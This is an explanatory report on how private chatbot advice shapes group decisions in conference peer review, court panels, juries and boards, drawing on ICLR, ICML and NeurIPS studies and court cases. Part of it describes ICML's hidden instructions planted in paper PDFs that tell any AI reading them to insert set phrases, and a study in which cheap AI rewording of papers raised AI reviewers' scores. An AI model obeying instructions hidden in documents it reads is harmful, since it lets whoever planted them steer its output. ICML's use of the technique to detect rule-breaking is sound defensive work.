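At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), three or more reviewers usually read each paper. Each writes a review and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 5 means just below the standard for acceptance and 6 just above it. The authors reply, and the reviewers can read each other's reviews and change their scores. An area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper, and more senior organizers make the final decision. The area chair doesn't have to follow the majority. The organizers of NeurIPS, a similar conference, tell area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that their judgment largely determines which papers get in.

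When a reviewer consults a chatbot, the advice is private, as Anna's was, because the other reviewers and the area chair see only the finished review.

Reviewers disagreed a lot before chatbots existed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites NeurIPS experiments showing that different reviewers would have made a different decision on about half of the accepted papers.

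### One AI-assisted review among several

The most detailed evidence on a single AI-assisted review comes from ICLR 2024. For *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) collected all 7,404 papers and 28,028 reviews and ran the reviews through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector. Such detectors sometimes flag human writing, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which GPTZero flagged reviews from before ChatGPT. They estimated that at least 15.8 percent of the reviews were AI-assisted. About half of the papers had at least one such review. The published version, by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), adds an open-source detector and gives the same figure.

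AI-assisted reviews gave scores that were 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper. Because the comparison was within each paper, the gap can't be explained by AI users happening to receive better papers. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review gave the higher one 53.4 percent of the time.

A gap that small might never affect a decision. To test this, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had none. The two papers had to have the same number of reviews and matching scores on all but one. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted 8 could be paired with a paper whose three human scores were 6, 5 and some other number, such as 7. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content. The paired papers therefore differed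 mainly in whether the remaining review was AI-assisted.

ICLR accepted papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than the matched papers without one. Among borderline papers, whose matched human scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6, the difference was 4.9 points, over an acceptance rate of 73.6 percent without AI. If half of the 5,132 papers in the comparison had an AI-assisted review, as the pairing implies, 3.1 points is about 80 papers. Given the p-value of 0.024, the overall effect could plausibly be anywhere from less than half a point to almost six points.

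The matching could also hide some of an AI-assisted reviewer's influence. ICLR's public record keeps only final scores, so if that reviewer had persuaded the others to raise their scores, the researchers would have matched the paper with one that received those higher scores without persuasion.

### Kinder to weak papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) tested in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* whether reviewers who use AI favor papers written with AI. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, compared with 0.25 points higher for other papers.

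AI-assisted reviews favored AI-assisted papers mostly because they were lenient toward weak papers. When another human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For good papers there was almost no difference. AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones, so they benefited more. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 points to 0.10, which could be chance.

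The leniency might come from the reviewers, since those in a hurry may both use a chatbot and avoid harsh scores. But at least part of it seems to come from the AI. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a score between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. Reviewers who used AI were much better than GPT-4o at telling good papers from bad ones, so most of them were probably not just copying a score.

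Area chairs seem to have taken the AI-assisted scores roughly at face value. Sharma and colleagues estimated how strongly ICLR's decisions depend on a paper's average score, and each point multiplied the odds of acceptance by e^3.327, or about 28. ICLR 2024 papers had 3.79 reviews on average, so an extra 0.14 points in one review should multiply the odds by

e^(3.327 × 0.14/3.79) ≈ 1.13

That is a 13 percent increase, close to the 13.8 percent that Russo Latona and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, given how uncertain the second figure is, but it suggests that area chairs did not discount these reviews. The rest of the panel still provided some protection. AI-assisted reviews agreed with the final decision 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for human reviews, and when they disagreed with it on middling papers, they had nearly always recommended accepting a paper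 that ICLR rejected.

### What a detector cannot show

All these results depend on software that classifies reviews by their wording. It would probably class a review as human if the reviewer adopted a chatbot's opinion of the paper but wrote the text herself. It may also flag a review by someone who reached his own judgment and used a chatbot only to correct his English.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) tested how often the second mistake happens. The detector MELD flagged only 0.1 percent of reviews from before 2023, but it flagged 39.5 percent of older human reviews after an AI had polished their language and kept every point. Another detector, GigaCheck, flagged 7.7 percent of the polished reviews.

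Both mistakes would tend to make the measured effect of AI advice too small, because some reviewers labeled "AI-assisted" received no advice and some labeled "human" did. The reviewers' own habits could make the measured effect too large, because comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between the people who chose to use AI and those who didn't.

### A randomized trial

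The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) addressed that problem in 2026 by randomly assigning some reviewers and papers to one of two rules. One rule banned AI. The other let reviewers use it to understand the paper, find related work and polish their writing, but not to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the organizers' top priority was that reviewers not delegate their evaluation to AI.

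ICML showed each reviewer's rule on AI use only to that reviewer. The other reviewers and the area chair did not know who could use AI, so any AI advice a reviewer received was private.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an experiment at ICML. From 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to limited AI use in review, ICML randomly assigned a tenth to a ban on AI use. Each of the remaining papers could have some reviewers who were allowed limited AI use and others who were banned from using it.

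| | AI banned | Limited AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The rule made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews were 7 percent longer when ICML allowed AI, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. An earlier experiment found that padding reviews with useless text raises their ratings, so the ICML reviews may not have been better.

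ICML also took 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either rule and randomly assigned each to one of the two. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points.

### Why the two results differ

The trial compared two rules on AI use, and many reviewers did not follow them. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, and 36.5 percent of those with limited permission admitted at least one forbidden use. Kim and colleagues point out that the rules still changed behavior. Among the 1,920 reviewers, the detector classified 48 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent under limited permission. If AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.14 points, as at ICLR, this 13-percentage-point difference in use would change the average score by less than 0.02 points,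 too little for the trial to detect.

The acceptance rates in the table are more informative. The share of reviews showing signs of AI was about 22 percentage points higher when ICML allowed it, or about 0.8 extra AI-assisted reviews per paper. If each one raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, the acceptance rate should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was half a point lower, and a rough calculation of the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 1.7 points. This comparison is imprecise because the two conferences used different detectors and ICML ran its detector on only a sample of reviews. A true effect of about one point per AI-assisted review would fit both results.

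The effect at ICML may also have been smaller because its reviewers used AI for different things. Of all the surveyed reviewers who had used it, 74 percent had used it to edit or polish their own text and 67 percent to understand the paper. Among those with limited permission, only 15 percent admitted asking it about strengths and weaknesses. By contrast, the reviews that GPTZero flagged at ICLR could include some that a chatbot wrote entirely.

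Newer models are a less convincing explanation. Reviewers at ICLR 2024 had access to the chatbots of 2023, but later models are not obviously stricter. When Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 papers from ICLR 2026, the average score was 7.3 from GPT models, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from the human reviewers.

The trial therefore shows that allowing reviewers limited AI help had little effect on ICML's decisions. It doesn't show what happens when a reviewer asks a chatbot for a verdict. One survey respondent described being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment." In the same survey, consistent with the experiments on confidence, 57 percent of the reviewers who used AI said it had made them more confident in their evaluations, although average confidence in the trial was almost the same under both rules.

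### Experiments that record the conversation

An experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 should give better evidence on how reviewers use AI. For each paper, a volunteer reviewer randomly gets no AI, an AI with little guidance or an AI with structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which kind of help the reviewer had. NeurIPS also records everything the reviewer and the AI write to each other, so researchers could tell whether a reviewer asked for an explanation of a theorem or for an opinion, which no detector can do.

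As of early December 2026, NeurIPS does not seem to have published any results from the experiment. The volunteers may also behave better than usual because they know NeurIPS is recording them. Outside the experiment, the NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers to share papers with "any unsanctioned LLMs."

In an earlier experiment, ICLR randomly chose reviewers for its 2025 conference to receive private AI advice on their reviews instead of on the papers. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025), authors' replies were 48 words longer on average when the reviewer had been chosen for feedback, and those reviewers also answered at greater length. Baumann and colleagues report that 27 percent of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The feedback was meant to improve the discussion without arguing for or against the paper, much like the AI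 facilitators that helped groups choose among job candidates.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) describes a larger trial of shared advice, in which the AAAI conference added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor problems. An area chair who saw the label could take this into account.

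### Reviewers who find the same problems

A panel of reviewers is useful partly because its members notice different things. Gusev measured how much their reviews overlap by having an AI model list every problem in each review and match the problems that appeared in more than one review of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If Ben lists five problems, Carla lists eight and one problem is on both lists, their overlap is 1/5, or 20 percent.

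At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in November 2026.

| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in each review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems in the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

So reviewers raised as many problems as before, but different reviewers raised the same ones more often. This overlap also rose, though by less, in the latest data from NeurIPS and ICML and at two groups of journals.

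To see whether AI was involved, Gusev compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. At ICLR 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD had flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Similar wording can make matching problems easier to recognize, but it probably explains only a small part of this difference, since overlap rose by just 0.9 points when an AI rewrote pairs of old human reviews from outlines of their points. The difference also doesn't seem to arise because reviewers whose natural style resembles AI writing raise more predictable criticisms. Before ChatGPT, the reviews with the highest MELD scores did not overlap noticeably more than the others.

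AI may not explain the whole increase from 2026 to 2027. Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, perhaps because some reviewers reworded a chatbot's criticisms. ICLR also changed its review form in 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses. This could have directed reviewers toward the same major flaws, which would not be a problem.

Some of the shared criticisms may come from parts of the paper that people tend to skip. Gusev cites a finding by Ghosh and colleagues that AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from the appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms from the appendix rose from 11.3 percent in 2026 to 27.6 percent in 2027. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-assisted reviews contained more summary and less assessment of originality. If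 several reviewers on a panel use AI, they may all give too little attention to whether the paper's idea is new.

Baumann and colleagues call this kind of similarity a "hivemind" effect. They used another detector's labels to class 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Across different papers, these reviews were slightly more alike than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467, on a measure where 1 means the closest possible match in meaning. The difference was larger when they had AI systems review the same 60 papers. Reviews of one paper then had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the reviews that ICLR had received. The AI systems often asked generic questions that would suit almost any paper. Nobody had edited their reviews, so this comparison probably exaggerates how alike two AI-assisted reviews would be.

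Estimates of whether a typical panel now has one AI user or several depend heavily on the detector. MELD flagged 63 percent of reviews at ICLR 2027, while GigaCheck flagged 17 percent. If flagged reviews were spread among papers at random, 69 percent of three-reviewer panels would have at least two flagged reviews at MELD's rate, but only 8 percent would at GigaCheck's.

### What the area chair loses

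Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla review a paper, and Anna and Carla both complain that it lacks a comparison with an older method. If they got the complaint from the same chatbot, an area chair who treats their reviews as independent on this point counts the same evidence twice. The complaint may still be correct, but the area chair would have to check the paper to find out, and may not bother because two reviewers agree.

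The area chair also misses whatever Carla would have noticed by herself. If the chatbot is generous to weak papers, Anna and Carla might both give a 6 to a paper that Ben gives a 3. Ben would look unusually harsh, although his might be the only independent judgment on the panel.

Scores from reviews that seem AI-generated predict the final decision less accurately than scores from human reviews. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers from ICLR 2026 that had both kinds of review. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher 82 percent of the time, and the average AI score did so 71 percent of the time. This gap may be partly because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is more reliable. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked AI-written, which would widen the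 gap even if those reviews were right.

Reviewers who rely on similar models can also be misled by the same rewording. Baumann and colleagues had an AI rewrite papers without adding new experiments. The rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper, raised scores from AI reviewers by 0.45 points on average, and tended to work on both GPT and Claude. Authors usually can't find one change of wording that would appeal to three independent human reviewers.

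AI advice might still be worth having if it makes each review much better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews are now better, by every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts. Journal editors and authors had judged those human reviews unusually good. By Gusev's count, the loss of variety at ICLR was about one distinct problem in 20, so a fairly small improvement in the average review could make up for it. But the count doesn't distinguish typing errors from fatal flaws. King and Worthington's result also concerns only the quality of individual reviews, and three reviewers who submitted the same excellent AI review would give the area chair only one opinion.

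Area chairs use AI too. Of the 160 who answered ICML's survey, 47 percent had used it for their work as area chairs. Almost half of those who described their use had used it to combine the views in different reviews. ICML had given them no specific guidance. At ICLR 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of AI in up to 49 percent of area chairs' written recommendations. Among papers with similar scores, those with an AI-assisted recommendation were more likely to be accepted. A paper with a 50 percent chance of acceptance without one would have had about a 55 percent chance with one.

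The area chairs don't seem to have copied the AI's verdicts. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, it accepted 19 percent, while the real area chairs had accepted 47 percent. Area chairs may have found AI more useful for writing up acceptances. But a paper has several reviewers and usually only one area chair, so if AI misleads the area chair, fewer people could notice.

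### Reviewers who ignored the ban

ICML checked for violations of its ban by hiding instructions in the papers. A person reading the PDF could not see them, but they directed any AI that read the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers picked each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every review that contained both. The organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at about 1 in 10,000.

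*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted the 795 reviews they had written, which left some area chairs looking for new reviewers. ICML requires many authors to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on those terms. It rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers.

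The check mainly caught people who had uploaded a paper and pasted the AI's answer into their review. Reviewers could avoid it by rewriting the text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. If the 22.5 percent rate of admitted AI use in the survey was typical of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, ICML missed more than 2,000 others who broke the rule. Some of them may have used AI only to polish a paragraph.

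Reviewers who admitted questionable use often blamed their workload or said they had not known what was allowed. The limited-use rule did not mention checking a paper for technical errors, for example, and 41 percent of the reviewers under that rule had used AI for it. The hidden phrases also turned up in about 2.9 percent of the reviews under that rule, compared with 1.5 percent under the ban, but ICML took no action over the limited-use reviews.

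Area chairs could not have relied on the ban to identify independent reviews, even if ICML had shown them which reviewers were under it. The detector Kim and colleagues used classified only about half of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written.

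## Courts, tribunals and boards: reported cases and surveys

Judges and jurors, like Anna's panel but unlike most peer reviewers, talk to each other before they decide. US appeal judges usually sit in threes and can each publish a separate opinion, so the public mostly learns that a judge used a chatbot when the judge chooses to mention it. Jurors deliberate in secret and announce only a verdict, so a juror's chatbot use mostly becomes public when somebody reports it. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is, and none of them shows what the group would have decided without the chatbot. They do show what colleagues and courts can do once they find out.

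### A dog in a hot car

In September 2023 a woman in Washington, D.C., left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes with the windows open a few inches. It was 98 degrees Fahrenheit (37 Celsius) outside. Firefighters freed the dog well before the woman came back. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature inside the car. In *Ross v. United States*, the city's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by two votes to one. Shanker (2025) wrote for the majority that common knowledge could not fill this gap in the evidence.

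The dissenting judge, Deahl, thought everybody knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. As a check, Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long, at that temperature and with the windows down a few inches. The answer was that it was "very harmful". Deahl then asked about an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at 25°F (−4°C). This time the answer was that it depended on factors such as the dog's coat and access to shelter. Both answers matched Deahl's view that the court had been right about the German shepherd and was wrong about Cinnamon.

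Deahl printed both questions in the dissent, so the majority could try the same method on a case it chose. The court had once ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. Shanker asked ChatGPT what such a car would have been worth and got an answer of $3,000 to $5,000. If a confident answer from ChatGPT could fill a gap in the evidence, the court would have decided that case wrongly too.

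Deahl replied by asking ChatGPT the narrower question of whether one could say beyond a reasonable doubt that the car was worth more than $1,000. The answer was now that it likely was, but that this depended on the car's condition and mileage, which is roughly what the court had held. When Deahl asked about the dog in the same terms, the answer was still yes.

This exchange revealed that ChatGPT's answer about the car depended on whether the question asked for an estimate or for near-certainty. The majority could not have discovered that if Deahl had written only that some research supported the dissent. The printed question also lets any reader see what it left out. It mentioned the open windows but not the shade, which the majority thought might have kept the car cooler, or the animal control officer's testimony that Cinnamon "looked fine". (Deahl thought there was hardly any shade.)

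Deahl also had three law clerks ask ChatGPT the question about Cinnamon. The wording of the answers varied, but all began with "Yes". Repeating a question like this shows whether an answer is a fluke, but it can't reveal a mistake that the chatbot makes every time. Testing the chatbot on a case with a known answer works better for that. If Anna showed her colleagues what she had typed, Carla could ask the chatbot about a surgeon whose complication rate the hospital had already worked out by hand, and see whether it miscounted the emergency operations there too.

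ChatGPT probably didn't affect the result in *Ross*. Deahl, who dissented, called its answers "color commentary" and said that it was definitely not a good proxy for common knowledge. The opinions cite each other's footnotes, so the judges must have exchanged drafts before the court released them. The majority therefore saw ChatGPT's answers before the decision was final and kept its position.

The third judge, Howard, joined the majority and wrote separately about the risks of judges using AI. Howard's main concern was confidentiality. The court announces which judges will hear a case only a week before the argument, so a judge who pasted the briefs into a chatbot before then could reveal who was on the panel, and one who asked for help with a draft could leak the decision. Howard thought Deahl's questions were too general to reveal anything. But a question general enough to be safe also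 leaves out most of what makes the case difficult, as the missing shade illustrates.

### A trampoline and an insurance policy

Deahl referred readers to an earlier opinion by Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Newsom wrote it in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, which Branch (2024) decided for a panel of three. A landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. Someone was later injured on it, and the landscaper's insurer refused to defend him. The two sides disputed whether the work counted as "landscaping" under his policy. Newsom proposed that judges consider whether chatbots could help them establish what ordinary words mean.

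Newsom agreed with the majority opinion in full, according to *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings. Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains that the majority ruled for the insurer because the landscaper had said in his application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment. The panel could therefore decide the case without relying on a chatbot's definition of landscaping, although the title of EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) suggests that the chatbot influenced the outcome. Newsom's opinion may have mattered more to later judges than to the panel. In *Ross*, Howard described Deahl as following in Newsom's footsteps.

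Judges who volunteer that they used AI are probably not typical of judges who use it. University of Oxford's *United Kingdom* reports that by September 2025 an English judge had, for the first time, disclosed using AI to help produce a judgment. In the United States, National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) describes letters from Congress about two federal trial judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, whose decisions contained serious factual errors linked to apparent AI use in their chambers. Trial judges normally decide alone, so those two would have had no fellow judge to test the chatbot on another case, as Shanker did.

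### Jurors

Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports the clearest recent case of a chatbot reaching jurors. During jury selection for a murder trial in Dallas, Georgia, in June 2026, a prospective juror asked ChatGPT about the case and told other prospective jurors what it had said. A court clerk told the judge, who held that person in contempt, released the rest of the jury pool and rescheduled the trial for November. If the person had kept quiet, the court might never have known, and the chatbot's answer could have gone into the jury room as one juror's opinion.

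National Law Review reported no known case, as of late June 2026, of a court overturning a civil verdict because a juror had used AI, but said some such use had probably gone undetected. It also reported that half of Americans said in 2026 that they had used a chatbot, up from a third in 2024. That figure indicates how many jurors would know how to use a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how many use one during a trial.

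Cases involving search engines give a better idea of what one juror's private research can do. The Law Gazette describes an English trial over a punch that broke a man's cheekbone. When the jurors went home on January 28, 2021, they were split five to seven. That night the foreman searched for "How hard is it to break bones?" According to the prosecutor, what he found changed other jurors' minds. The jury convicted, and the foreman later received a suspended prison sentence.

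This case is unusually close to Anna's situation, although no AI was involved. The jury had taken a position before the search, only one member did it, and the outcome followed soon afterward. The jury was almost evenly divided, which is when a single member's information can matter most. But some jurors might have changed their minds the next morning anyway.

Courts usually find out that a juror has done outside research because jurors talk about it. *Juror jailed after web search halts murder trial* (BBC) describes a Welsh murder trial in which an usher overheard a juror telling others about the law on joint enterprise, under which people can be guilty of a crime they helped someone else commit. The judge had to discharge the jury, and the juror went to prison for four months. The research would have been much harder to detect if the juror had let it change their vote without mentioning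 it to anyone.

### Outside information and expert jurors

Courts tell jurors to decide from the evidence presented at trial, because both sides can challenge it there. The rule applies even if outside information is correct. Eckler (2026) describes a Tennessee malpractice case about doctors who had not given a pregnant patient epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction. During deliberations, one juror went home and read the warning label on an EpiPen. The label was presumably accurate, but neither side had a chance to explain whether it applied to that patient.

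Jurors also bring their own knowledge to a case, and courts can't ask them to forget it. *People v. Maragh*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 2000, concerned a man tried over his girlfriend's death. The prosecution said that he had punched her in the abdomen and that she had died from loss of blood. A defense expert testified that she had not lost enough blood to die from it, and that an air bubble in her bloodstream was a better explanation.

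Two of the jurors were nurses. One told the other in their shared hotel room that this amount of bleeding could cause ventricular fibrillation, a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat, and that she had seen it happen to patients. She told the whole jury the same thing the next day. The other nurse shared her own estimates of the blood loss. The jury acquitted the man of manslaughter but convicted him of criminally negligent homicide. After other jurors described these discussions, the trial judge ordered a new trial, and the state's highest court eventually upheld that order. The court objected to jurors presenting a professional opinion to the others with the force of "private, untested truth".

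New York State Courts' *6.02.5 Competency of Juror as Witness or to Impeach a Verdict*, an official guide to the rules of evidence, gives examples of when judges have allowed jurors to draw on their own knowledge and observations and when they have not. A juror who worked in a hospital and had limited medical experience could give her lay opinion about inserting an intravenous line. Another juror did nothing wrong by happening to notice, while walking to dinner and riding a bus, how much one can see through a car's rear window. But a juror who deliberately ran an experiment to test a witness's identification of the defendant, and told the others the result, created enough risk of prejudice to warrant a new trial.

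A chatbot's answer resembles both kinds of forbidden material. Suppose Anna had been on the *Maragh* jury and had asked a chatbot whether so much bleeding could stop someone's heart. She would have been doing research, like the juror with the EpiPen. If she then repeated the answer, she would have given the jury a medical opinion that no lawyer could question, as the nurses did.

In some ways a chatbot is a bigger problem than the nurses on the jury in *Maragh*. Lawyers can ask about people's jobs during jury selection, and the prosecution argued that the defense should have objected to the nurses then. Nobody can object in advance to a chatbot that a juror consults halfway through the trial. The other jurors could also ask a nurse about the patients she had seen, whereas a juror who consulted a chatbot would know only what was on her screen.

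The two comparisons also lead to different rules about what Anna may do. A nurse on a jury may use her training to form her own judgment, but she should not pass on professional conclusions to the other jurors. Courts forbid research even if the juror tells no one, so by that standard Anna would break the rules as soon as she typed her question.

A court might still uphold the verdict. The New York guide describes a civil case in which a juror visited the scene of the accident without permission. The court let the verdict stand because the juror had not told the others anything that could harm the plaintiff's case and was the only one who voted for the plaintiff. New York's courts have treated such visits more strictly in criminal cases.

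Jurors may also ask a chatbot about the law, and the answer can mislead them. National Law Review points out that a chatbot's explanation of negligence may ignore which state's law applies, or whether the case is civil or criminal. A lawyer on the jury can also mislead other jurors about the law. New York Appellate Digest (2025) summarizes a case in which two jurors swore that a third, an attorney, had told them they did not always have to apply the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The appeals court postponed its decision so that a hearing could establish what had happened.

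Hall (2011), in *People v Davis*, another case about a lawyer on a jury, wondered whether trying to separate professional expertise from life experience might be futile. Chatbots make that boundary harder to defend. It would be misconduct for Anna to ask a chatbot about blood loss during the trial, but if she had learned the same fact from the same chatbot a year earlier, she would just have been a juror who knew something about blood loss.

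### Proving what a chatbot did

New York allows jurors to testify that outside information reached the jury, but not about how it affected anyone's vote. Federal courts have a similar rule. Judges adopted it because they feared that hardly any verdict would survive if losing parties could question jurors about who had bullied or persuaded whom. So even if a court establishes that one juror repeated a chatbot's answer in the jury room, it can't ask another whether that changed their mind. These courts have deliberately chosen not to investigate the influence share that researchers would like to measure.

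The outcome of a case can depend on which side has to prove harm. At a criminal trial in Georgia, a juror shared legal definitions she had found through Google. The defendant argued that at least one of them contradicted his defense. The Georgia Court of Appeals (2013) required the prosecution to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the definitions had not harmed him. The prosecution could not, so the court reversed the denial of a new trial. If the defendant had needed to prove that the definitions changed the verdict, he would probably have failed, since nobody could ask the jurors. The same would be true of definitions from a chatbot.

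A chatbot exchange can leave better evidence than a spoken conversation. If the juror has kept the chat, a court can read the exact question and answer, whereas the *Maragh* judges had to rely on what jurors remembered the nurses saying. But jurors can delete chats, and a court first needs a reason to look. The New York guide mentions a juror who discussed a murder case with other people during the trial and then destroyed the evidence.

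In a Massachusetts murder trial that ended without a verdict in September 2026, eleven jurors were ready to find the defendant not criminally responsible and one disagreed. Casey (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*, reports that the defendant's lawyer asked for a record of the dissenting juror's calls and texts during working hours on the days of deliberation. The allegation concerns phone use, and the report doesn't mention AI. If a lawyer did suspect a juror of using a chatbot, such a record would not show a question the juror had typed at home the night before.

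Nobody has a reliable count of how often jurors do their own research. *Jurors and the use of extraneous material during deliberations*, a comparison of cases from England and Australia, says that such cases arise but are rarely reported. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, notes a lack of statistics in Australia and cites a 2010 English study in which a small minority of jurors broke the rules on internet use.

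A small minority of jurors can still affect many juries. Suppose 2 percent of jurors would ask a chatbot about their case despite the judge's warning. The chance that a jury of twelve includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

So more than a fifth of juries would have an advised member, and nearly nine out of ten of those juries would have only one. If few jurors break the rule, the typical affected jury has one advised member, like Anna's panel.

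### Boards and arbitration tribunals

Company boards, arbitration tribunals and public committees are harder to study than courts. Directors can usually read whatever they like before a meeting, so a director who asks a chatbot about a proposed merger may break no rule, and nobody has a reason to report it. Minutes usually record a board's decisions but not how each member prepared. Parties to an arbitration have often agreed to keep the dispute confidential, so an arbitrator who noticed something odd about a colleague's draft would normally raise it in private.

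That leaves surveys as the main way to find out how many members use AI. General surveys of employees are a weak substitute, because their questions don't cover cases that respondents were helping to decide. Wording also matters a great deal. A director who had a chatbot shorten a 300-page folder and one who asked it how to vote would both answer yes to "Do you use AI to prepare for meetings?" ICML avoided this problem in its survey of reviewers by asking about different uses separately.

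To be useful, a survey would have to ask members whether they had sought an AI's opinion on one recent decision, whether they had told their colleagues before the vote, and whether the body had a rule about this. The last answer affects how far to trust the others, because people have more reason to lie about something that a rule forbids. Who pays for the survey also matters, since a company that sells AI software to boards benefits from high reported use.

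Hidden use is the hardest part to measure, because people who conceal it from colleagues may also conceal it from an interviewer. If 40 percent of a tribunal's members had used AI on their last case and half of those users denied it, the survey would show 20 percent. Survey researchers can reduce this problem by having each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. An individual's "yes" then reveals nothing certain about that person, but researchers can still estimate the overall rate. If 70 percent answer yes, about 50 of those points come from people who got heads. The other 20 come from the half who got tails, so the real rate is about 40 percent. The method needs a large sample, which is difficult to get from a group as small as professional arbitrators.

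Without such figures, it is hard to know whether a board should worry more about one advised member or several. Suppose each member of a nine-person board has a one-in-three chance of asking a chatbot about the same proposal, independently of the others. The board would have exactly one advised member 12 percent of the time and two or more 86 percent of the time. Two directors who agreed might be repeating the same answer without either knowing that the other had asked.

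## Rules that could keep a group's judgment independent

Courts, arbitration bodies and lawmakers have begun to write rules on AI use for people who decide cases. Most of these rules concern confidentiality, accuracy and responsibility for mistakes. Fewer address how one member's use of a chatbot affects the other members. One way to compare the rules is by whether they would reveal that Anna and Carla had relied on the same chatbot. This matters because if a majority of a panel copies one model, the panel will be wrong whenever the model is wrong.

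### Banning AI

The simplest rule forbids AI altogether. *Conduct of jurors* (2025), the New Mexico Supreme Court's instruction for jurors in civil trials, bans search engines and other internet sources and adds, "This prohibition includes the use of artificial intelligence (AI), such as ChatGPT". It applies to all cases pending or filed on or after December 31, 2025, and binds jurors 24 hours a day until the verdict.

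National Law Review advises defense lawyers to ask for a jury instruction that names generative AI, not just "internet research". A juror who would never look up the defendant online might otherwise see no harm in asking a chatbot what "negligence" means. Nobody seems to have tested whether naming AI makes jurors use it less.

If everyone obeyed a ban on private AI advice, no member would have a hidden source and no two members could share one. But the group would also lose the benefit of good advice. In the jury example, good advice to Anna raised the panel's accuracy from 65 to 79 percent. A court has a strong reason to accept this loss, because the two sides can't challenge what a juror reads at home, but a hospital panel deciding whether a surgeon is safe has less reason to accept it.

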